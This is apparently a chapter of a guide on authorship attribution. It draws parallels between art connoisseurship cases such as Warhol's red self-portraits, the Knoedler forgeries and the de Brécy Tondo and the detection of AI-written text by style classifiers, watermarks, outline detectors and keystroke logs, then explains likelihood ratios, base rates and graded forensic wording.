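Auction houses have a vocabulary for these cases. Christie's (2024) defines its terms for pictures as follows:

| Heading in the catalogue | What Christie's means by it |
|---|---|
| The artist's name alone | A work by the artist |
| "Attributed to" | Probably a work by the artist, in whole or in part |
| "Studio of" or "workshop of" | Made in the artist's studio or workshop, possibly under supervision |
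| "Circle of" | From the artist's period and showing the artist's influence |
| "Follower of" | In the artist's style, but not necessarily by a pupil |
| "Manner of" | In the artist's style, but of a later date |
| "After" | A copy, of any date, of a work by the artist |

All of these are Christie's opinions. Christie's guarantees authorship only for works catalogued under the artist's name alone, so the buyer of a "studio of Rubens" can't claim under the authenticity warranty if the picture turns out to have come from somewhere else.

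The terms grade several things at once, though they look like a single scale from the master's own hand to a distant imitation. "Attributed to" covers both doubt about who the artist was and doubt about how much of the work the artist did. A picture that Rubens may have painted alone and one that he probably painted half of could both be labelled "attributed to Rubens". "Manner of" also indicates a date. "Studio of" identifies where a work was made but not who painted it, much as a watermark identifies a provider's tool but not what the user contributed.

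### Warhol's Red Self-Portraits

Some pictures from Andy Warhol's workshop are harder to attribute because he may never have touched them. In 1964 he made a series of silkscreen self-portraits. The following year he lent the acetates, the transparent films used to make the screens, to the magazine publisher Richard Ekstract. A commercial printer in New Jersey used them to make about ten more self-portraits, all with red backgrounds, without Warhol present.

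Joe Simon-Whelan, a film-maker, bought one of the pictures in this series in 1989. The Andy Warhol Art Authentication Board rejected it twice. The board also rejected another from the series, although it accepted that Warhol had signed, dedicated and dated it. The critic Richard Dorment recalls in Air Mail's *Keeping It Real* that he took up the case because the board refused to explain itself.

In The New York Review of Books, Dorment set out the case for attributing the pictures to Warhol. Warhol's assistants often did the printing, but a former employee said that only Warhol worked on the acetates, so the creative step was his. Warhol's manager, Paul Morrissey, recalled that Warhol telephoned the printer with detailed instructions about colours and inks. The signed picture had gone to Warhol's dealer and appeared in the first catalogue of his complete works, in 1970. The catalogue's author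 swore that Warhol had helped choose it for the cover.

Reva Wolf, an art historian and paid expert witness for the Warhol Foundation, defended the board in a letter to The New York Review of Books. She argued that the red portraits had no hand-painting, were on cotton instead of Warhol's usual linen, and were identical to one another, whereas the 1964 portraits varied. She knew of no other paintings on canvas that Warhol had sent out to be made this way in the 1960s. She also argued that his signature was weak evidence that he had made a work, since he would sign almost anything.

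The two sides agreed on most of the physical facts, so laboratory tests could not have settled the dispute. They disagreed partly about how closely Warhol had supervised the work, and The Art Newspaper calls the lack of supervision the crux of the board's rejection. The evidence on supervision is mixed. One of the printers signed a statement in 2003 that he had never dealt with Warhol or anyone acting for him, but in 2004 he signed another saying that Warhol had supplied written instructions and colour samples. He had been out of the building when Ekstract arrived, so his account of the meeting was second-hand.

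The other disagreement was about what makes a work a Warhol. If he had to make it by hand, the red portraits are not Warhols, and neither are many accepted pictures that his assistants printed. If he only had to direct the work, the answer depends on those instructions. If his approval is enough, the signature and the 1970 catalogue are strong evidence that the portraits are his. Morrissey told The Art Newspaper that they were made outside the studio "like thousands of things he authorised". In the same article the dealer Ronald Feldman, who had once owned Simon-Whelan's picture, said that Warhol "really cared about authorship" and stayed close to production.

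No court decided between them, because Simon-Whelan, who sued in 2007, withdrew his claims in a settlement in 2010. By then the foundation had spent more than $7 million on its defence. The foundation disbanded the board the next year. When Ekstract put his own red portrait up for sale, he called the series "souvenirs of an event", according to The Art Newspaper's *A Warhol of disputed authenticity and chequered association heads to auction* (2022). The estimate was $500,000 to $700,000, while one of the 1964 portraits had sold for $3.7 million in 2006.

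The same three rules give different answers for AI work. Someone who publishes the result of a one-line prompt has approved the text without directing it much. If they instead supply the outline, reject four drafts and dictate the conclusion, they have directed the text, though they still haven't written its sentences. An examiner can avoid the Warhol board's difficulty by investigating the wording, the direction and the approval separately, because each has its own evidence.

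### What rewriting does to a model's style

Style comparison can address only the wording, and editing weakens that evidence, as compression and cropping weaken the traces in a picture. Modarres and colleagues measured this effect by having GPT-4o mini paraphrase the answers of their eight models. They then tested whether a classifier using all the style and meaning features could identify the original model. Guessing would again be right 12.5% of the time.

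| Version of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% |
| About a third of the sentences paraphrased | 77.9% |
| Whole answer paraphrased | 71.9% |
| Whole answer paraphrased, then stripped of its opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation | 55.9% |

So much survives partly because GPT-4o mini was told to keep every fact, example and qualification, the broad layout, and roughly the original length. The paraphrase therefore preserved the content the original model had included. A human editor who cuts half the examples and reorders the rest would probably remove more.

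After a full paraphrase, the classifier could barely tell the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 apart. It was right 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Short passages are also harder to attribute. Given only 50 words of the most heavily altered answers, the classifier was about 27% accurate with words from the end and about 22% accurate with words from the beginning. This makes it hard to attribute each paragraph of a jointly written document separately.

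A larger problem arises before anyone edits the output. The researchers trained the classifier on three collections of prompts and tested it on a fourth, with 40 prompts for each of five tasks:

| What the models had to do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Give advice or argue a case | 95.3% |
| Write a story or scene | 87.8% |
| Explain a concept | 84.7% |
| Combine supplied notes | 39.4% |
| Rewrite a supplied passage | 35.9% |

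A model that rewrites a supplied passage determines mainly the wording, whereas one that gives advice also determines the points and their order. Different models also reword text in similar ways. In joint work a person often supplies the text, so the 35.9% is a better guide than the headline figure of 81.4%. The classifier recognised 75% of rewrites by Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 12.5% of those by GPT-4.1, which is no better than guessing. These percentages are rough because there were only 40 rewrites per model.

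If the person's original draft survives, the examiner can have every candidate model rewrite it and subtract what their versions have in common. This raised accuracy on rewritten text, but only to 48.8%.

### How editing dilutes a watermark

Every word that a person replaces takes some of a text watermark with it. In the earlier green-list example, 130 of 200 tokens were in the favoured half, which gave a $z$ of 4.24. Suppose an editor replaces the second half of the text. The 100 surviving tokens should include 65 favoured ones and the editor's 100 tokens about 50, so the expected result is

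$$z = \frac{115 - 100}{\sqrt{50}} = 2.12$$

This is no stronger than the result for an unedited text of 50 tokens.

Scattered changes do more damage than this. Because each split depends on the preceding token, a new word spoils the test at its own position and the next.

| Edit to the 200-token text | Expected $z$ |
|---|---|
| None | 4.24 |
| Second half replaced | 2.12 |
| Half the tokens replaced, at random positions | 1.06 |
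| Every second token replaced | 0 |

In the last case, half of the model's words remain, but none follows the word that determined its split. A watermark that uses several preceding words loses even more of its signal with each change. Rijo reports that detection of OpenAI's textGrain drops to 17% after 25% of the words change.

Adding human text dilutes the mark more slowly. If $m$ tokens still have the bias in a text of $n$ tokens, this example gives

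$$z = \frac{0.15\,m}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

A marked 200-token passage inside an 800-token article therefore also scores 2.12. Here the examiner can recover the signal by testing each passage separately, since the marked one alone still scores 4.24. Testing four passages raises the risk of a false alarm from about one in 100,000 to about one in 25,000. An examiner who tries hundreds of overlapping passages has to allow for all of them.

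A faint watermark doesn't imply that AI contributed little, since the text may be short or predictable. OpenAI adds that the description "OpenAI-generated" may become less meaningful after extensive changes.

### Who had the ideas and who wrote the prose

Someone who replaces every word of a model's essay may still be presenting the model's argument. Desai and colleagues therefore asked leading models for two separate judgments on each text. By ideas they mean what the author decided to say, including the claims, events and organisation. By prose they mean the words. Claude Fable 5.2 did best on a sample of 860 documents:

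| Ideas | Prose | Typical case | Right about the prose | Right about the ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | An unaided essay | 100% | 100% |
| AI | Human | A person writes up a model's plot | 100% | 98.0% |
| AI | AI | A model writes from a short prompt | 96.5% | 89.2% |
| Human | AI | A model polishes a person's draft | 81.2% | 99.3% |
| Average | | | 94.4% | 96.6% |

It is hardest to tell whether a human or an AI wrote the prose when the ideas are human and the prose is AI-written. ProseLens, a detector trained to judge prose, was right about only 48.2% of such texts. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy on the prose of these texts fell from 80.3% to 35.4% when it argued that a text must be human because a date placed it before chatbots. Such a date is unreliable evidence because a model can easily polish an essay from 2015 without changing the date.

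*IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise AI ideas in human prose, using only 50 stories. Seventeen computer science students and academics wrote their own versions of AI stories from outlines, without seeing the originals. Fable 5.2 recognised the source of the ideas in 49 of the 50 stories and Gemini 4 Argon in 15, so this ability varies widely among models that are otherwise similar.

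The same researchers built a detector, also called IdeaLens, that classifies documents from their outlines. Software outlines each document by listing the purpose and content of each part, such as an account of an event followed by a judgment of it. During training, a model also paraphrased the outlines to remove wording carried over from the original. The researchers trained the detector on a million web documents that Pangram had labelled as human or AI. ProseLens was trained on the full text of the same documents, with the same labels.

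To test IdeaLens, the researchers had GPT models write documents from increasingly detailed plans. When the prompt gave only the topic, IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the documents as having AI ideas. When the prompt contained a full outline of a human document, the rate fell to 6.8%, although a model had written every word. With outlines of AI documents, the rate stayed above 96%. ProseLens flagged 86.5% of the documents written from full human outlines, so IdeaLens's lower rate comes from reading outlines instead of prose.

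But the detector only infers who thought of an idea, based on which kinds of content were common in the human and AI documents it was trained on. It tends to classify checkable sources and open problems as human, and claims that go beyond their evidence as AI. It may therefore attribute a person's vague ideas to a model, or attribute a model's output to a person when the model had good research notes.

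This distinction was central to a dispute in August 2026. Pangram classified a *Wall Street Journal* article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated, and he replied, "Of course I used AI". Paul Gigot, the editor of the opinion pages, defended the article as Druckenmiller's genuine opinion but offered no chat logs or other evidence of how Druckenmiller had written it. IdeaLens gave a 98.3% probability that the ideas came from AI, which Rajendhran and colleagues stress is only a prediction. Even if that prediction is correct, the article could still express Druckenmiller's genuine opinion, because people can sincerely adopt an argument that came from a model, just as Warhol could approve a picture that he had not printed.

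### When a text counts as AI-edited

Detectors sometimes disagree because they define AI prose differently. In the test collections in the study by Desai and colleagues, any human text that has passed through a model counts as AI prose. In one collection, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words, or about 20 in a 1,000-word essay. Pangram uses the label "AI-assisted" only when the changes exceed a threshold, and it estimates the amount of change from how many short runs of words still match. An essay with 20 corrected words can therefore be AI prose under one definition and human under the other, even if nobody disputes how it was edited.

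For this reason, the researchers did not score Pangram on human ideas in AI prose. It also affects how to interpret Fable 5.2's 81.2%, because some of its "errors" may be lightly corrected essays that most readers would call human.

Different definitions of AI editing suit different purposes. A publisher that bans all AI editing needs to know whether a model touched the text, while a school that allows spelling corrections needs to know how much changed. A detector with a threshold for editing may still flag light edits. On one set of student essays, Rajendhran and colleagues found that Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% after a model had made minor corrections and 94.3% after it had rewritten them while preserving the content. IdeaLens flagged 0.5% and 2.6%, respectively. Before comparing two verdicts, an examiner should find out what each detector counts as editing and, if the earlier draft exists,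 count the changed words.

### Naming the human author

A model can sometimes go further and name the person who wrote a text. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 single human-written texts, again without a list of candidates. It named the writers of 55% of some 15,000 anonymous reviews, never publicly attributed, from a 2020 machine learning conference, and the accounts behind 31% of recent Reddit comments.

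The model mostly recognises people whose writing it has seen before. It correctly attributed none of the reviews by people whose names it rated as unfamiliar and 76% of those by people whose names it rated as very familiar. On Reddit, its success rose from 2% for accounts with no recent activity in the forum to 69% for those with more than 500 posts there in the past year. Fable 5.2 also did better on longer stories, identifying who wrote 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

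Much of the evidence of authorship is in the subject matter. Given only topic keywords for 34 research papers, Opus 5.5 named one of the authors 12% of the time. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% with the full text. Reviewers were also far easier to name when they cited their own work. In joint work, the person named may therefore be the source of the ideas, or just the best-known writer on the subject, while someone else operated the model.

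AI rewriting hides some people's identities much better than others'. After Gemini 4 Argon paraphrased human Reddit comments, Opus 5.5's success rate at identifying the commenters fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. For 34 stories by authors very familiar to the model, Opus 5.5 named the right author for 32 before paraphrasing and an average of 27.5 afterwards. Models named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of the reviews that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated.

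A model's confidence is informative but not enough to support an accusation. When Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time, so about one name in eight was wrong. Imitations can also mislead a model. Opus 5.5 wrote comments in the style of Reddit users, given only their usernames and the forum. For 74 of the 166 accounts that it knew well and had recognised from real comments, it later attributed at least one of its own two imitations to the real user. The examiner should also keep personal data out of the session, because in an early run a coding tool quoted the account holder's email address when it attributed that person's text.

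### Drafts, version histories and keystrokes

Records of the writing process can provide evidence missing from the finished text. A version history stores successive states of a document, and a keystroke log stores each insertion and deletion and when it was made. Someone composing a text usually pauses, goes back and changes things, while someone copying one out tends to type long, uninterrupted runs with few revisions.

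Art historians look for similar signs. Rubens's *Homage to Ceres* exists in eight versions. The painter of one in St Petersburg built up the architecture in wet paint as the work went along. A Swiss version is missing part of a decorative border. Büttner concludes that the copyist forgot it, a typical mistake when someone copies a motif instead of constructing it.

*Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) cites a 2024 study that distinguished composed essays from transcribed ones with 99% accuracy. Davalos and Zhang examined 1,447 sessions in which people wrote with suggestions from GPT-3, along with records of programmers at work. For comparison, they simulated 400 writing sessions in which someone pastes in nearly the whole text and edits it lightly.

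| | Typical largest burst of text | How well the classifier recognised it (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing with little or no AI | 242 characters | 0.61 |
| Writing with AI suggestions | 167 characters | 0.94 |
| Simulated wholesale pasting | 1,477 characters | 0.998 |

The scores combine the share of cases the classifier found with the share of its identifications that were right. It mistook only one of the 1,447 real sessions for wholesale pasting. It had the most difficulty separating sessions with little AI use from those with ordinary AI help. The classifier therefore suits a school that allows such help, but a normal-looking record is weak evidence that the writer worked alone.

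The score is near-perfect partly because the researchers defined the pasting that the software then found. Real students may behave differently. The method caught 82.5% of simulated cases in which the writer pasted in smaller chunks, and a person who retypes an AI text at a natural pace could evade it altogether. Software can also forge the timing. The GPT-3 suggestions were at most 30 tokens long, so the sessions provide little evidence about people who accept whole paragraphs from a current model.

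Innocent people can produce a suspicious record too. A writer may dictate a chapter, paste in one drafted in another program, or resume work done offline. Davalos and Zhang conclude that a flag can prompt a discussion of a shared timeline but can't support a finding of misconduct. They also want error rates checked across groups first, because people writing in a second language pause differently.

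Version histories have the same weakness as Drewe's archive, because someone can prepare the contents. A student can ask a model for an outline, a clumsy first draft and a better second one, then paste them in over a week. Even a genuine keystroke log can't show where the ideas came from. The people who wrote stories from AI outlines composed their own sentences, so a log of their typing would probably have looked like a log of ordinary writing.

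The most useful check is to compare records that different people or companies hold. If the document's history shows a 600-word insertion at 9.14 p.m., the examiner can look for those words in the writer's other files and chat history. A chat that returned the same passage at 9.12 suggests that the AI wrote it, while a notes file from the previous week containing the passage suggests that the writer did, unless the notes also came from an AI. The chat also shows whether the writer supplied the argument or asked the AI for one.

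### Chains of several models

A text may pass through several models before a person sees it. The paraphrase experiment by Modarres and colleagues also tests a short chain, in which one of eight models wrote each answer and GPT-4o mini rewrote it. The classifier's 71.9% accuracy means that the first model often remained identifiable. However, every answer went through the same second model, so that model's style couldn't help or mislead the classifier in choosing among the eight. In a real case, the examiner may not know that there was a second model. Comparing the text with ordinary samples could then identify the model that rewrote it and miss the one that supplied the content.

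The origin of a text's ideas can also remain detectable after several models have processed it. In the IdeaLens experiment, models extracted outlines from human-written documents and another model wrote new texts from them, but the detector usually classed the ideas as human. It can't identify which person the ideas came from or distinguish between models. If Gemini planned an article and Claude wrote it, IdeaLens should therefore class the ideas as AI-generated without identifying Gemini.

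Watermarks respond differently to different chains. Suppose that two providers use the green-list method with separate keys, and each one's model writes half of a 400-token text. Each detector should find 130 favoured tokens in its own model's half and about 100 in the other, which gives

$$z = \frac{230 - 200}{\sqrt{100}} = 3$$

Both results would be fairly strong, since text without the watermark would score that high only about once in 740 tests. If the second model instead rewrites the whole text, its watermark should reach a $z$ of 6 and the first model's should fall to about zero. So a text with one strong watermark may still have been drafted by another company's model.

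Two positive results don't reveal the order of work either. One model may have drafted the text and the other revised parts of it, or a person may have joined two separate answers. An agent's log may record each handover. Without such a record, the examiner needs dated intermediate versions and can test each one as a separate item.

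## Weighing the evidence and wording the conclusion

After tracing an item's record and running the tests, an examiner may have conflicting results. Counting how many point each way is a poor way to decide between them, because one result can far outweigh several others. The forgeries sold by the Knoedler gallery in New York are a good example.

### Conflicting evidence at Knoedler

From the mid-1990s until shortly before it closed in 2011, the Knoedler gallery sold more than 30 fake paintings as works by Jackson Pollock, Mark Rothko and other Abstract Expressionists. Pei-Shen Qian, a painter in Queens, made them, and Glafira Rosales, a Long Island dealer, brought them to the gallery.

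Rosales said that a collector had bought the pictures from the artists in the 1950s and that his heir wished to remain anonymous. She had no invoices or letters to support this, and she changed her account of who had helped the collector buy them. When the International Foundation for Art Research examined one of the supposed Pollocks in 2003, it doubted the story and declined to accept the picture as a Pollock.

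Many people who knew the artists' work still admired the paintings. Knoedler gave the buyers of one Rothko a list of specialists who had viewed it. At a trial in 2016, some of these specialists testified that they had never authenticated it.

Analysis of the materials exposed the fakes. Kallir credits James Martin with proving that the materials were anachronistic or untypical of the artists. For example, a fake Pollock that sold for $17 million in 2007 contained paint that wasn't available until after Pollock's death in 1956.

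Some made-up numbers show why a finding of modern paint outweighs specialists' approval. Suppose that specialists approve 90% of genuine Pollocks and 30% of the forgeries good enough to reach a leading gallery. Approval is then three times as probable for a genuine picture as for a forgery. Suppose that laboratories report modern paint in one genuine Pollock in 1,000, through a mistake or an unnoticed repair, and in 40% of those forgeries. That finding is 400 times as probable for a forgery. Approval from three specialists who worked independently would be 27 times as probable for a genuine picture, which is far too little to offset the paint finding.

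A condition report is the main protection against overlooking a repair. It records any restoration and helps decide which tests to run, and Sloggett calls it the key document in art attribution. Sloggett also notes that when rival connoisseurs testified in court, judges and juries often had to assess the experts' standing instead of the evidence about the work. Asking each expert how often a forgery would have passed the same inspection returns the argument to that evidence.

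### Two AI verdicts on one Madonna

The de Brécy Tondo is a round painting of the Virgin and Child that closely resembles part of Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*. Its former owner thought Raphael had painted both, but most experts considered the Tondo a Victorian copy, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

In 2023 researchers from the universities of Nottingham and Bradford used facial recognition software to compare the faces in the two paintings. CBS News' *Artificial intelligence study determined a painting with mysterious origins is likely a Raphael* gives a similarity of 97% for the two Virgins and 86% for the two children. The researchers treated anything above 75% as identical. Scientific American's *Mystery Portrait May Be a Raphael, Artificial Intelligence Suggests* reports that many art historians rejected their attribution to Raphael.

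Art Recognition, a private company, then ran its own system on the picture and got an 85% probability that Raphael had not painted it. We Wealth's *Authenticity in Art* says this system analysed brushstrokes. Art Recognition's *Raphael* attributes the disagreement to differences in how the two systems work, and gives Bradford's score as 95% instead of 97%.

Artnet News' *Researchers Used Facial Recognition Technology to Identify a Long-Lost Painting by Raphael* reported the similarity score as a "97 percent chance" that the Tondo is by Raphael. But the software's score measures only how similar two faces are. A copyist tries to reproduce the face, so a good copy should score highly too. If 95% of Raphael's own repetitions and 85% of careful copies scored above 90%, a score that high would be only 1.1 times as likely for a Raphael as for a copy. To find the real ratio, the researchers would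 need to test the software on many known copies.

The two results may not conflict. A faithful copy by another painter would have Raphael's faces but the copyist's brushwork, which roughly matches the two systems' results.

Art Recognition's 85% does at least concern authorship, but its meaning depends on calibration. In a well-calibrated system, about 85% of the pictures that receive this score are by someone else. The figure also depends on the mix of pictures used for calibration. If half were by Raphael, the evidence favours another painter by 0.85 to 0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. Someone who had given the Tondo a 20% chance of being a Raphael should then lower that to about 4%, not 15%.

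The same mistakes are easy to make with AI outputs. A text whose embedding is 97% similar to those of a set of Claude's answers does not have a 97% chance of being by Claude, because two models' answers to the same question can be nearly as similar. A model's stated confidence may also be poorly calibrated.

### Likelihood ratios and base rates

For evidence $E$ and two competing explanations, $H_1$ and $H_2$, the likelihood ratio is

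$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

To get a probability that $H_1$ is true, the examiner also needs a prior, which is how probable it was before the test. Bayes' rule combines them:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \mathrm{LR} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

Sloggett cites a 2012 study arguing that Morelli's comparisons of ears and hands followed this rule. A rounded ear is good evidence that Palma Vecchio painted a picture if he often painted such ears and other painters seldom did.

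Suppose a newspaper in Madrid receives a reader's letter in Spanish and suspects that ChatGPT generated it. $H_1$ is that the letter carries textGrain, OpenAI's text watermark, and $H_2$ is that it does not. For Spanish, the detection rate is 69% and the false-positive rate is 1%, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 69.

Suppose 5% of the letters reaching this newspaper carry the mark. Of 2,000 letters, 100 are marked, and the detector finds 69 of them. It also flags 19 of the 1,900 unmarked ones. The probability that a flagged letter is marked is therefore 69 out of 88, or 78%. The remaining 22% chance that it is unmarked is a large risk if the newspaper plans to accuse someone.

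A negative, with its ratio of about 0.31, lowers a prior of 50% only to 24%. The same calculation for Romanian uses the 42.2% detection rate that OpenAI measured before strengthening the mark in that language:

| Probability of a mark before the test | After a Spanish positive | After a Romanian positive | After a Spanish negative | After a Romanian negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41% | 30% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
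| 5% | 78% | 69% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 95% | 91% | 7% | 13% |
| 50% | 99% | 98% | 24% | 37% |

The first row is typical of a large sweep, in which the newspaper tests every letter without any reason for suspicion. The Decoder (2024) warned that an earlier, unreleased OpenAI watermark would produce many errors when applied to large volumes of text, even though its false-positive rate for individual texts was low.

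The prior has to come from evidence other than the test, such as invoices showing which AI services the writer paid for. If the newspaper picked out the letter because it sounded like ChatGPT, it has already used the style to raise the prior and can't count the style again. A detector needs a prior to turn a pattern of words into a probability of authorship. An examiner who receives such a probability, for example Anthropic's estimate of how likely Claude is to have written part of a text, should therefore ask what prior it is based on.

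The ratio is less certain than it looks. The 1% in OpenAI's tests is a target for the detector, as Rijo notes, and the actual rate on letters to a newspaper could be different. If it were 3%, the ratio would fall from 69 to 23, and the 78% to 55%.

Editing lowers the detection rate. In a test on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced detection from about 92% to 66%, according to Luis A. (2026) in *Tus textos de ChatGPT tendrán una huella invisible que podrán delatarte*. At the 17% detection rate for texts with a quarter of their words replaced, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 17 if the false-positive rate stays at 1%. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.84, which is almost no evidence.

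Some misses are due to the detector, not the mark. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that when editors replace a fixed share of the words, the miss rate of textGrain's published detector falls more slowly with text length than the best possible test's. A better detector could therefore change the ratio for a text even if the text has not changed since the first test.

Other watermarks may provide much stronger evidence. On 2 December 2026, Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reported detection rates of 91–95% with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At those rates, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of at least 910 and would raise a prior probability of 5% to about 98%. Mistral and OpenAI used different tests, so the figures don't show how much better Mistral's method would do on the same letter.

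### What a yes-or-no result hides

A ratio of 69 is an average over every positive, from the barest to the most emphatic. The green-list watermark makes the difference easy to calculate. In the earlier example, 65% of tokens were in the favoured half in marked text and 50% in unmarked text. If $g$ of 200 tokens are favoured, the likelihood ratio is

$$\mathrm{LR}(g) = \left(\frac{0.65}{0.5}\right)^{g}\left(\frac{0.35}{0.5}\right)^{200-g}$$

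With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the detector needs 117 favoured tokens to report a watermark.

| Favoured tokens | Detector's label | Likelihood ratio for a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Not found | 1/12,500 |
| 116 | Not found | 1.6 |
| 117 | Found | 3.0 |
| 130 | Found | 9,300 |

A difference of one token reverses the label but barely changes the evidence. The text with 116 favoured tokens is slight evidence for a watermark, although the detector reports that it found none. An examiner who is told only that the detector found a watermark has to use the average for all positives, about 100 here, which is far too high for a text with 117 favoured tokens and far too low for one with 130.

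OpenAI's detector doesn't show its score, so even an approved examiner can't tell a narrow pass from a clear one. OpenAI could give approved institutions the score without publishing it.

### Adding a style comparison

Suppose that the examiner also runs a style classifier on the letter and it names GPT. In the hardest published test of ATLAS, with unfamiliar kinds of text and new model versions, accuracy was 74.27% over five families. If the errors were spread evenly, each wrong family would receive a quarter of the remaining 25.73%, or 6.43%. The ratio for GPT over any other family would be

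$$\frac{0.7427}{0.0643} \approx 11.5$$

Multiplying this by the watermark's 69 gives almost 800, which would raise a prior of 5% to about 98%, but each step of that calculation is doubtful.

Classifiers confuse some pairs of models more often than others because those models write more alike. If every misclassified Gemini text were attributed to GPT, the ratio for GPT over Gemini would be 0.7427/0.2573, or only 2.9. The examiner needs a table showing how often texts from each family received each answer, since an overall accuracy figure doesn't show these differences.

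A source missing from the list can be even more damaging. The five families in the test did not include xAI's Grok, and in the study by Desai and colleagues, the judging models assigned most texts by Grok 4.7 to GPT. When there are several alternatives, the probability of the evidence if GPT is not the source is a weighted average:

$$P(E \mid \text{not GPT}) = \sum_j P(E \mid H_j)\,P(H_j \mid \text{not GPT})$$

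Suppose that the classifier labels 80% of Grok texts as GPT, and that Grok wrote one in five of the texts that are not by GPT. The rest come from the listed families, and the classifier labels 6.43% of those as GPT. It then labels 21% of all non-GPT texts as GPT, and the ratio falls from 11.5 to 3.5. If Grok were the only realistic alternative, the ratio would be 0.93, so a "GPT" label would be very slight evidence against GPT.

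The watermark can help here, since Grok should not carry OpenAI's mark. But the examiner must keep the hypotheses consistent, because the classifier tests for the GPT family and the watermark detector tests only for the mark, which GPT text from outside the EU does not carry by default.

### When tests fail together

Multiplying the likelihood ratios from two tests is correct only if the tests err independently under each explanation. The watermark detector and the style classifier may not, because a single paraphrase can make both fail.

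Suppose that people leave half of their marked ChatGPT texts alone and heavily paraphrase the rest. The detector and the classifier each miss 10% of the untouched texts and 80% of the paraphrased ones, so each misses 45% overall. Multiplying the overall rates gives about 20% for the texts that both miss, but the actual figure is 32.5%, the average of 1% for untouched texts and 64% for paraphrased ones. If about 93% of texts from other sources also get two negatives, then two negatives favor another source over ChatGPT by a factor of 2.9, not 4.6 as the multiplied rate would imply.

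Two positive results can also have a common cause. If half of the detector's 1% false positives were human articles that quote ChatGPT at length, and the style classifier also attributed all of these to GPT, both tests would be wrong on at least 50 in 10,000 texts from other sources. Multiplying their error rates predicts about six, so the combined evidence would be about eight times weaker than that calculation suggests.

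The correct calculation uses the second test's error rate among texts that have already received the first result:

$$P(A,B \mid H) = P(A \mid H)\,P(B \mid A,H)$$

The examiner runs both tests on texts of known origin, some edited and some not, and counts how often each pair of results occurs. If nobody has done this, it is safer to report the stronger result and describe the other in words.

Tests can also depend on each other through their training. Stephen and Andrea Frank, who use a neural network to analyse paintings, say that AI classifications are most reliable when scholarship or other scientific analysis corroborates them. Busby (2026), in *The Art of Connoisseurship*, reports their warning that the network is only as good as its training data, which comes from years of human scholarship. If such a network agrees with the scholars whose attributions it learned, some of that agreement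 is the same opinion counted twice. Similarly, IdeaLens and ProseLens both learned from Pangram's labels, so agreement among the three detectors is weaker evidence than agreement among three detectors with separate sources of labels.

The specialists who admired Knoedler's paintings were in a similar position. The paintings were by the same forger, and each one the market accepted made the next look more familiar.

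### Graded wording

Forensic scientists have developed a vocabulary for evidence that is neither worthless nor conclusive. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) published a guideline in 2015 that asks examiners to compare at least two explanations and report how strongly the findings support one over the other. Its example scale gives words for different ranges of the likelihood ratio:

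| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI's wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Weak support | A negative on a Spanish text (3.2 against a mark) |
| 10–100 | Moderate support | A positive on a Spanish text (69) |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong support | A positive at Mistral's reported rates (at least 910) |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong support | 130 favoured tokens out of 200 (9,300) |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | Very strong support | 100 favoured tokens out of 200 (12,500 against a mark) |
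| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong support | 260 favoured tokens out of 400 (87 million) |

The last row needs caution. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the laboratory tested the wrong file and got a positive result from it, the ratio can't be much more than 1,000, however many tokens are in the favoured half. Simple mistakes like this usually limit the strength of a very good test.

ENFSI's terms describe the evidence. A label such as "AI-generated" or "human" gives only a conclusion, without the alternatives or the strength of the evidence, and it can't show that a test was uninformative. Likelihood ratios also let an examiner separate the question of who painted a picture from how much of it they painted, which the auction term "attributed to" does not.

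Readers may mistake a graded phrase such as "moderate support" for "probably true". But with a prior of 1%, a likelihood ratio of 69 still leaves the watermark explanation less likely than not. The examiner should therefore print the ratio next to the words and explain that it is not the probability that ChatGPT generated the text.

Even the people who build the tests don't recommend treating the results as conclusive. The textGrain paper's first author, Li Xiang, told 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, that a watermark is only a lead for tracing a text's source. *A question of attribution* (Harris, 2023) found that connoisseurs and the makers of AI tools for art agreed that such tools may supplement human expertise but don't replace it. Investigators still shouldn't ignore a strong result, since human experts approved Knoedler's fakes.

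### A model conclusion

For the letter in Madrid, suppose that OpenAI's detector returned a positive, Anthropic's returned a negative, and a style classifier named GPT. The newspaper has no chat history or drafts. An examiner at an approved university could write this:

> The examiner compared two explanations for this Spanish letter of about 300 words: either an OpenAI model generated most of its wording with the textGrain watermark switched on, or the letter carries no such watermark because a person wrote it, another company's model generated it, or an OpenAI model generated it with the watermark off. OpenAI's detector found the watermark. In OpenAI's tests, it found 69% of marked Spanish texts, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. The result is therefore about 69 times as probable under the first explanation, which gives that explanation moderate support. This figure is not the probability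 that the first explanation is true, which also depends on the other evidence. Anthropic's detector found no Claude watermark. This slightly weakens the case for a recent Claude model, but the examiner assigns it no figure because they have no miss rate for Spanish letters. A style classifier attributed the letter to GPT. The examiner did not multiply this result with the watermark's because the classifier's error rate on Spanish letters is unknown, it was not tested on every plausible model, and editing could affect both results. The evidence supports attributing the letter to OpenAI as the provider, but it does not identify the model version, the account or the user. It also does not show whose ideas the letter contains, since a person may have written a draft that ChatGPT translated or rewrote. A matching chat from before the letter was sent would greatly strengthen the attribution. A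 copy of the same wording from before OpenAI introduced the watermark would rule out the first explanation. If tests on similar letters showed a false-positive rate of 3%, the ratio would fall to 23.

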